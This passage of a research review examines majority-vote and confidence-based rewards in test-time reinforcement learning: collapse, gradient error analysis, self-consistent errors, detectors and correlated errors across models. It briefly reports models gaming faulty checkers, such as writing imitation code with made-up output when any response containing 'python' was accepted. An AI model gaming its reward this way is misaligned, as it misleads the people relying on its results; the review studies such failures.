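| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all tokens | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the next-token distributions | Repetition |
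| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |

Majority voting and self-certainty were the most stable, with accuracy that declined slowly and did not collapse during the first pass through the data. He et al. suggest that voting avoids the other problems because it works on whole answers, so a model cannot raise its score by changing individual tokens.

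The probability reward favours short responses because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a score of 0.35, while a hundred give about 0.00003. The model became more confident and its responses too brief.

Averaging log-probability over the response's tokens removes this penalty on length but rewards adding predictable text. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model then repeats a phrase for another 800 tokens, each at −0.01, the average rises to −0.11. He et al. propose average log-probability as a likely fix for the shrinking responses. By their own formula, however, it is the same as the trajectory-level entropy reward, which failed in this comparison because the responses became repetitive.

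The good result for self-certainty may depend on the model and settings. Rahman and colleagues found that training on self-certainty collapsed in every case they tested. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, it collapsed after about 200 steps, while training on majority voting remained stable. They used the same training settings for both rewards, whereas He and colleagues tuned the settings for each reward separately, which could explain part of the difference in results.

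When He and colleagues compared majority voting directly with training on gold labels, they saw the same rise and fall as Shafayat and colleagues. Early in training, voting matched or exceeded gold labels on three competition benchmarks, but later accuracy fell while the agreement reward kept rising. Token entropy also dropped faster than it did with gold labels, whereas the other DAPO run produced high-entropy random text. Neither high nor low entropy therefore reliably indicates collapse.

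He and colleagues then tried to prevent the decline by changing the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly all the settings they tried. Using 32 rollouts per vote made the collapse happen sooner, which fits the earlier result that larger votes make the initially most common answer more certain to win. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

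They suggest that this may be a fundamental limitation and not an engineering problem. The search supports that view for one 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a large set of problems, but it covered only four kinds of setting and left the reward unchanged. Very small training sets were also an exception in their experiments, so majority voting does not always lead to collapse.

### When agreement outruns accuracy

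Training on votes can also stop helping long before it does any visible damage. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 questions themselves, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. For each question, they tracked the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer. This share rose much faster with voting than with the true answers. It soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off too, at around step 125.

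Yang and colleagues also report the final accuracy for AIME and two easier sets of questions, averaged over 16 samples per question:

| Questions | Before training | Trained on votes | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

Training on the majority vote almost tripled accuracy on AIME, but the gain was only 26% of the gain from training on true answers, compared with 39% on AMC and 67% on MATH-500. This is probably because the majority answer is wrong more often on harder questions, so more of the added agreement is on wrong answers.

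The column for true answers is more an upper bound than a realistic alternative. Yang and colleagues tested that model on the same questions it was trained on, and it may have memorised some of the answers. The majority share rose in both kinds of training, so a rise alone does not show which kind a model received.

### Which models last longer

The evidence comes mainly from small open models, most of them Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training problems are mostly mathematical, with short final answers that a program can compare. These experiments cannot show how long a much larger model would train before collapsing, or what would happen with essays and other work that has no single final answer. Even small models vary greatly in how long they take to collapse.

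He et al. measured reward accuracy, the share of rollouts to which the vote gives the same reward as the gold label would. A wrong answer that loses the vote counts as accurately rewarded, since it earns 0 either way. Reward accuracy can therefore approach zero only if almost every rollout either belongs to a wrong majority or is correct but loses the vote. On DAPO, reward accuracy collapsed by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

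Related models that had been trained to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning) did better. A fine-tuned version of the Llama model improved at first but later collapsed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout the run.

Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning more carefully by training copies of Llama-3.2-3B on the same 43,500 mathematics prompts, with either full reasoning or only the final solutions. Majority-vote training then produced substantial gains on test questions only for the copies that had learned from full reasoning. The gains were largest when the model had first been trained on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, but this extra training did not lead to substantial gains without the reasoning examples.

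They attribute the difference to reasoning faithfulness, or whether the working supports the final answer. OpenAI's o3 model judged samples of the rollouts for faithfulness, and a higher proportion passed after fine-tuning on full reasoning. By this standard, correct working followed by a 0 is a complete failure. The explanation is plausible, but the fine-tuning also changed the models' writing style and response length, so faithfulness may not be the only cause. The fine-tuned models could also still collapse after the 496 updates in Rahman and colleagues' standard run.

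He and colleagues use the time to collapse as a test for choosing which model to train. They record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, using settings that speed up the collapse. Seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families reached that point after between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer generally gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with gold labels. Testing all seven took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training them all with gold labels. The test as defined requires gold labels, because reward accuracy is measured against them, although He and colleagues present it as needing none.

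## Why wrong majority votes often do little harm

Before it fails, majority-vote training often works far better than the accuracy of its votes would suggest. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compiles six comparisons from two earlier papers, in which training on votes recovered 55% to 100% of the gain from gold labels, and 82% on average. When Wilson, Huang and Huang trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was correct on only about a third of the problems.

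In *TTRL*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 questions raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 66.4% to 85.2%. Sharpening the answers to each question using only that question's votes cannot explain this gain, because the answers that led at the start would have become more dominant and the vote's accuracy would have stayed close to 66.4%.

That model is a poor test case, however, because its training data probably included many of the questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that when given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In one of the surveyed studies, even random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points.

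Wilson and colleagues have cleaner evidence that training on votes for some questions improves the answers to others. They tested their model on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which were almost entirely absent from its training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of these (20%). Resampling from the same model corrects a wrong majority only about 7% of the time.

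### Mostly correct rewards are not enough

According to *TTRL*, wrong majority votes often do little harm partly because they still give most rollouts the right reward. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most of them differed from the majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0.

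The few incorrect rewards matter most. Suppose 6 of 32 rollouts give the wrong majority answer, 2 give the correct answer and the other 24 give various other wrong answers. Those 24 receive the right reward, so 75% of the rewards are accurate, but training still makes the wrong majority answer more probable and the correct one less probable. The model can improve only if some other effect outweighs this harm.

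### One update for the whole batch

Wilson and colleagues argue that the effect comes from the other prompts in the batch. For each prompt, training calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the reward fastest. It then adds these gradients together and makes a single change to the parameters, which affects the answers to every prompt.

In three models, with 64 to 128 prompts per batch, a prompt's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.83% of the change in its output. The multiple-choice experiments described earlier found a larger share, 8% in sets of 64, but they measured the gap between two competing letters instead of the change in the whole output. The gradients are also not very specialised. In a test on eight prompts, a step along another prompt's gradient changed a prompt's output more than half as much as a step along its own.

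A wrong vote has little influence on its own prompt. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had some correct rollouts but a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the combined update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Nearly all of this improvement came from the other prompts, which helped equally whether their rewards came from majority votes or gold labels.

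### Shrinkage and misdirection

For this to work, the errors from different prompts must not add up. Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the gold update, the one that gold labels would produce from the same rollouts:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_gold + E.

The shrinkage β is the fraction of the gold update missing from the vote update. The vector E is the part of the vote update perpendicular to the gold update. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of the gold update.

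Shrinkage works much like a lower learning rate as long as β stays below 1, while misdirection changes the direction of the update. With no shrinkage, an R of 0.25 turns the update by 14 degrees and an R of 1 by 45 degrees.

How misdirection depends on batch size follows from how vectors add up. If B vectors have a typical length s and an average pairwise alignment ρ, the squared length of their sum is

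B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

Unrelated vectors have an alignment of zero, so they partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of B. If they share a direction, the sum eventually grows in proportion to B. Applying this rule to both the errors and the gold gradients gives

R² = ε (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g),

where ε is the share of prompts with a wrong majority answer, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the gold gradients, and ρ_e and ρ_g are their alignments. The alignment of the errors, ρ_e, is the error coherence.

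Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, the errors are as large as the gold gradients, and the gold gradients have an alignment of 0.02. For a batch of 256 prompts with unrelated errors, R² = 0.4/6.1, so the misdirection is 0.26. If the errors are as aligned with each other as the gold gradients are, the misdirection rises to 0.45.

| Prompts per batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors | Misdirection, errors as aligned as the gold signal |
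|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 2,048 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

With unrelated errors, a large enough batch removes the misdirection, however many labels are wrong. With shared errors, it never falls below 0.40.

However, the formula does not limit shrinkage. Even if votes are wrong in completely unrelated ways, they could provide almost none of the gold update, so whether they provide most of it has to be measured.

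### What the gradients look like

Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every rollout, so they could calculate the update that any reward would have produced from those rollouts. They compared updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when their directions are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Even two gold updates from different prompts differ in direction, because each prompt adds its own noise. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the prompts in half and measured the cosine between the vote update from one half and the gold update from the other. To correct for noise, they divided this cosine by √(YZ), where Y is the agreement between two gold updates and Z is the agreement between two vote updates. The result estimates how closely the vote and gold updates would agree in an unlimited batch.

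| Model | Two gold updates | Vote and gold updates | Corrected agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

In all five models, the corrected agreement is 1 within the margin of error. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The intervals for the two Llama models are wide enough to allow a lasting difference of about 20 degrees between the two directions.

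The errors also looked unrelated when Wilson and colleagues compared individual prompts in Qwen3-4B-Base. On prompts where the majority answer was wrong, the average alignment was 0.0066 for the gold gradients, 0.0002 for the errors and 0.0007 for a random reward. Shrinkage was close to zero at the start, and at step 20 the votes still produced 98% of the gold update.

These comparisons exclude prompts on which the rollouts were all right or all wrong, because gold labels produce no gradient there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, that removed 92 of 256 prompts. Votes can still produce a gradient on a question the model never solves, and including the excluded prompts raised the batch's misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected agreement remained close to 1, at 0.985, so the extra errors also appear to be mostly unrelated. But a real batch contains more misdirection than the main results suggest.

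Some of the agreement may also come from the model learning to format its final answers. At the start, a third of its responses had no readable final answer, and such responses earn 0 under both rewards. In the run with gold labels, the share of responses with readable answers rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. Learning the required format would push the parameters in the same direction on every prompt, whether the majority answer was right or wrong.

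### Random errors and shared errors

Wilson and colleagues corrupted gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways to separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their coherence. In one version, they flipped the rewards of randomly chosen rollouts. In the other, they flipped the same share but applied one rule to every prompt, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

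| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected agreement, random flips | Corrected agreement, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the shared rule turned the update slightly away from the gold direction, while random flips left the expected direction unchanged. If each reward flips with probability ε, the average reward is 1 − ε for a correct rollout and ε for an incorrect one. The difference falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε, which shrinks the expected update without changing its direction.

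Random errors can still do harm over a whole training run. At a 30% error rate, the expected update is 40% of its original size, and the flips add noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a 30% error rate.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error by training models to add and subtract decimal numbers for 500 steps, with mistakes introduced into the program that checked the answers. Random mistakes mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When it accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse, because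 the models could add that word and still calculate the answer correctly.

The number of checking mistakes did not reliably predict the damage to training. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at first, but training ended worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided rule taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The checking errors were artificial and did not come from majority votes, but the results support the idea that shared errors can do lasting harm.

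### Training on wrong votes alone

He and colleagues tested an extreme case in which almost every vote was wrong. They sampled 64 answers to each DAPO problem from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and chose 32 problems on which a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. Training used eight rollouts per vote. One or two majority answers were correct at a few early steps, and none were correct after step 100. Even so, accuracy improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and the model did not collapse.

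In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-scoring rollout was usually wrong. The model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. This is weaker evidence about voting, because the reward was the model's confidence in its own tokens and two problems is a very small sample.

Both results fit the idea that training on a question with a wrong label can still improve the answers to another question. They do not show what the model learned. Some of the gain could come from better formatting, and there was no comparison with a reward for format alone.

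A small training set does not always prevent collapse. When Wang and colleagues applied test-time reinforcement learning to the AIME 2025 questions, training collapsed for both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which initially answered 0.8% of them correctly, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which initially answered 0.3%. Unlike He and colleagues, they measured accuracy on the training questions, where reinforcing wrong answers harms accuracy most directly.

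### When the errors stop cancelling

Training on votes and training on gold labels can produce different results even if the updates at each step are nearly the same. After 20 steps in Wilson and colleagues' runs, the average accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 points with gold labels. The accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with gold labels. Training on votes therefore achieved 90% of the gold-label gain for single answers but only about a quarter of it for majority answers. It mainly taught the model to give its existing majority answer more often.

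One reason may be that small errors build up over many steps. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors from steps 3 to 11 and found an average cosine of 0.03 between them, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold updates. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have with unrelated errors. Nine steps are too few to show whether this continues, and they do not show that the build-up caused the difference in final accuracy.

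They also predict that wrong votes will not cancel out when a model has the same misconception about many questions, because those votes would push its parameters in the same direction. Their shared-rule flips support this for a single update, and Egashira and colleagues' experiments support it for full training runs. Neither study tested majority votes on questions affected by the same misconception.

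They also predict that errors will accumulate when training returns to the same prompts. Their own runs could not test this, because 26 steps of 256 prompts covered less than a quarter of the training set. He and colleagues provide the best evidence against a simple version of the prediction. In their main comparison of training-set sizes, which used random samples of DAPO problems, training on 32 problems remained stable although the model saw each one 600 times. Training on sets of 512 or more collapsed, including a run on 16,384 problems that the model went through only slightly more than once. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. The model also reaches unanimous votes quickly on small sets, and after that they produce no further updates.

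Wrong labels that stay the same throughout training do seem harmful. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes on wrong answers the model had produced earlier. They first removed the 16.4% of these "wrong" labels that turned out to be correct. Replacing 10% of the correct labels with wrong ones lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. With only wrong labels, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box, and its pass@k was lower than the original model's for every k tested above 1.

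This does not contradict the results for fresh votes, which change along with the model, unlike fixed labels. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current majority answers with those of the original model. The two sets were almost equally accurate, at 35% and 33%, but the older labels gave only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current ones. Zhu and Kang did not vary the number of passes and the age of the labels separately, so how much of the damage came from repetition cannot be determined from their experiment.

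Errors could become shared at constant-answer collapse, because wrong votes for the same answer on many prompts would not cancel out, even in a larger batch. If so, error coherence should rise before accuracy falls. Wilson and colleagues' measurements do not test this because they stopped at 26 steps, whereas the DAPO runs described earlier peaked only after several hundred. Tracking error coherence through a run that collapses would test the prediction.

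## How agreement hides errors

Measuring error coherence, the alignment of gradient errors across prompts, requires gold labels. Without them, disagreement among rollouts is one of the few signs of an error. If a question has one correct answer and the rollouts give two, at least one must be wrong. Training on agreement removes this sign, whether the rollouts converge on the correct answer or a wrong one.

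### What a unanimous vote is worth

Suppose five voters answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 30% of the time. If they err independently, all five are right 16.8% of the time (0.7⁵) and all five are wrong 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). A unanimous answer is therefore right 98.6% of the time. A four-to-one majority is right 92.7% of the time and a three-to-two majority only 70%, so answers with narrower majorities need more checking.

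If the voters instead share every error, every vote is unanimous and 70% of the answers are right. Each voter is as accurate as before, but the group is now unanimously wrong on 30% of questions instead of 0.24%. The vote count can't be used to find these errors because it is the same for every question.

Even a little copying makes a unanimous answer much less reliable. If all five voters copy one voter's answer on 20% of questions and answer independently on the rest, a unanimous answer is right only 81.6% of the time.

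Rollouts from one model are separate random draws, but training the model on their votes makes them nearly always unanimous, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Errors that a model repeats

Models also repeat errors without any training on votes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample. For each question, they generate one answer by choosing the most likely next word at each step, then sample 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They treat two answers as equivalent if a language-inference model classifies each as implying the other. A wrong first answer is a self-consistent error if the other 15 are all equivalent to it, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

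Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The tests covered nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia (TriviaQA) and science (SciQ) questions. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that resampling cannot reveal. Like other consistency scores, these error counts depend on the sampling temperature.

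Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, uses differences in meaning, rather than wording, to detect errors. A program samples several answers, groups those that imply each other and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia in ten differently worded sentences, six saying Canberra and four saying Sydney. Counting each sentence separately would give an entropy of 2.30 nats, but the two groups give 0.67. If all ten sentences say Sydney, semantic entropy is zero, the same as if all ten said Canberra.

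Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with three other kinds of detector. One uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and another asks the model whether its own answer is true. The third is a probe, a small network that learns from labelled examples to predict errors from the model's internal activations. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

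| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Across four models and both sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. The samples agree on all of these errors but vary on some correct answers, so a correct answer can have higher entropy and look more likely to be wrong. The probe's weaker results on self-consistent errors are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee them. They suggest that a model's internal activations also distinguish these errors less clearly from correct answers.

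Tan and colleagues propose a cross-model probe as a remedy, shown in the last row of the table. The method passes the question and the first model's answer through a second model and trains another probe on the second model's activations. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the original probe scored 0.83 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.85, and using a 70-billion-parameter one instead raised it to 0.88. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave the original probe no weight. The method requires only one pass through the second model, but it needs labelled examples for training.

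### What reward accuracy leaves out

In test-time reinforcement learning, a correct answer can be among the samples and still lose the majority vote. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 370 of the MATH-500 questions, then sampled 32 answers to each. At least one answer was correct on 93.0% of the questions, but the majority answer was correct on only 83.2%. So on 36 questions, the model produced a correct answer that lost the vote.

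A smaller gap between these two figures is not always an improvement. Shen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, a high-school competition:

| | Before training | Trained on votes | Trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 46.1% | 56.1% | 64.6% |
| Questions with a correct majority answer | 27 | 26 | 31 |
| Questions with any correct answer in 32 | 36 | 31 | 37 |

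On nine questions before training and five afterwards, the samples included a correct answer but the vote did not choose it. The number fell because the samples for some questions no longer included a correct answer, not because the vote had become more accurate. This happened even though the accuracy of a single answer rose by ten points.

Reward accuracy barely revealed such problems. In the MATH-500 run, it fell only from 94.7% in the first 15 updates to 94.2% in the last 15. In those last updates, 82% of the incorrect rewards were false positives, meaning that wrong answers were rewarded. As in the earlier experiments, average accuracy stayed high because scattered wrong answers correctly earned 0.

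In an example from Shen and colleagues, 18 of the 32 rollouts for one question give the same wrong answer, 10 give the correct one and 4 give other wrong answers. Only the last four receive the right reward, so reward accuracy for the question is 12.5%. If the batch also contains nine questions on which every rollout is correct, reward accuracy for the whole batch is 91%. But those nine questions produce no update, so the entire update from the rewards comes from the question with the wrong majority.

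### How the correct answer disappears

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual questions through training. They used three models of three to seven billion parameters and four sets of competition-style mathematics questions, with 64 rollouts per vote. The extinction window is the early period in which the correct answer can still win some votes, before a wrong answer takes over permanently.

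Hwang and colleagues observed the same pattern with single-letter answers, but here the models wrote out their reasoning. At first, the majority answer changes from one step to the next. Eventually, a wrong answer appears in more than half the rollouts and wins almost every vote.

Lin and colleagues looked at the MATH-500 questions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong or answering much less accurately. On these questions, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. The share of correct samples fell from 41.1% while the majority answer was still changing often to 3.3% once it stopped changing. If each sample has a 3.3% chance of being correct, about a third of 32-rollout groups contain no correct answer, so even a perfect checker would often have nothing to reward.

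Lin and colleagues argue that average accuracy hides the scale of the damage. Across the three models and two of the question sets, they classed 21.6% of questions as "degraded" and only 0.7% as "learned", but the two definitions are not symmetrical. A question counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by more than 20 points. A fall from 90% to 65% therefore qualifies, even though they describe degraded questions as having gone from correct to incorrect. To count as learned, a question must start below 15% and reach at least 50%, so a rise from 30% to 90% does not qualify.

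The counts are also hard to reconcile with the averages. For Llama on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues class 53.8% of questions as degraded, with an average fall of 63 points. Together with their other categories, this implies a final accuracy of at most about 45%, but they report a rise from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two results may come from different checkpoints. The loss of correct answers is consistent with the AMC results from Shen and colleagues, but the ratio of 31 degraded questions to each learned one is not a reliable measure of harm relative to benefit.

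### Watching for changes in the majority answer

Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard to detect the extinction window without gold labels. It tracks each question's flip rate, the share of the last five steps at which the majority answer changed. If the majority answers were 12, 15, 12, 12, 15 and 15, the answer changed at three of the five steps, so the flip rate is 0.6. A high flip rate means that the majority answer is still unsettled, and a falling rate means that it is settling.

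TTRL-Guard responds in three ways:

- It reduces the weight of a question's reward while the flip rate is high. At a flip rate of 0.6, the weight is 0.7, or 0.49 if the leading answer also has more than 60% of the rollouts.
- While the flip rate is above 0.3, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the rollouts.
- If a question was once contested but one answer now has more than half the rollouts on average, it skips updates on that question 70% of the time, for up to a quarter of the questions at each step.

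The flip rate can show that a question's leading answer has stopped changing, but not whether that answer is correct. TTRL-Guard therefore treats a contested question that settles on a wrong answer the same as one that settles on the correct answer. It also does little when a wrong answer leads from the start. Such a question never has a high flip rate, so TTRL-Guard never skips it and only reduces its weight to 85% of the usual value.

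Slowing the process down still raised average accuracy over the four question sets, from 24.1% with ordinary test-time reinforcement learning to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. For Llama on MATH-500, the share of questions that lost any accuracy fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. Lin and colleagues say that the method works best when the model's starting accuracy is between 30% and 70%, and that the method's settings may need tuning for each dataset. That tuning would normally require some gold labels.

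### Checking the winner before rewarding it

Shen and colleagues propose TRUER, a method that uses labels only for questions outside the main model's training set. They first train a separate model, the rectifier, to judge solutions to questions with known answers. The rectifier writes a short reason and gives a score from 0 to 9. Its training gives extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers, where popularity is misleading.

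The rectifier then stays fixed while the main model trains on new questions. It scores a solution that reaches the majority answer and accepts that answer if the score is at least 5. If it rejects the answer, it checks the second most common one. If it rejects both, no rollout for that question earns a reward.

In one question, the task is to find the smallest integer x at which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The correct answer is 1, but a common mistake gives 3. TRUER rejected 3 and rewarded 1 on three occasions when the question came up in training, and the final model trained with TRUER answered correctly in 24 of 32 attempts. After ordinary majority-vote training, all 32 answers were 3. Shen and colleagues chose this question because the difference was unusually large.

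In the MATH-500 run, most of the benefit came from withholding rewards. Shen and colleagues applied both methods to the same 92,160 rollouts. TRUER reduced rewarded wrong answers from 4,012 to 1,081, but unrewarded correct answers rose from 1,088 to 2,284. When the majority answer was wrong, TRUER switched to the correct answer 48 times and gave no reward 357 times. It also accepted a wrong runner-up 25 times. On one question, it rejected the wrong answer on all eight visits but never found a replacement, and the model still got the question wrong after training.

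TRUER raised single-answer accuracy in all nine combinations of model, rectifier and question set that Shen and colleagues tested. In three repeated runs of Qwen3-1.7B on AMC 2023, TRUER averaged 60.0% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for majority voting and 64.7% for gold labels. Using a second model as a judge was not always enough. On AIME 2024, a 1.7-billion-parameter rectifier without the special training gave 19.0%, below the 20.2% for majority voting, while the trained version gave 21.5%.

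### Asking several different models

A developer can also look for disagreement by paraphrasing the question or asking other models. Other models help only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

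Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by estimating how attractive each wrong answer was to other models. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than these estimates predicted.

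Tan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but they measured agreement differently. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. That figure includes questions that Llama answered correctly, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also required Llama to repeat the error in every sample.

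Other researchers measure error correlation, which is 0 if one model's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 if they always coincide. For repeated samples from one model, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a standard formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between pairs. Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones. However many voters there are, the number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 3.3 in this case.

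*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which labelled 1,000 sentence pairs by whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of these, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all the pairs, hardly better than the best single model, at 71.8%. The answer key was a majority vote among 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

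Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Their main panel had ten judges, created by giving five small open models two prompts each. They also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, leading models from three different companies. These models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates instead of fixed choices, and compared 30 answers from one model with 30 from different models.

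| Votes | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 10 judges from small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error*: 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error*: 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |

The rows come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the panels. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the last column describes how much information the votes contain about an average and does not predict the majority vote's accuracy. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

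Adding more models cannot remove errors that they share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analyses voters whose errors all depend partly on a common factor, and finds that even a very large committee has a nonzero error rate. A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions and the best was right on 90.5%, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

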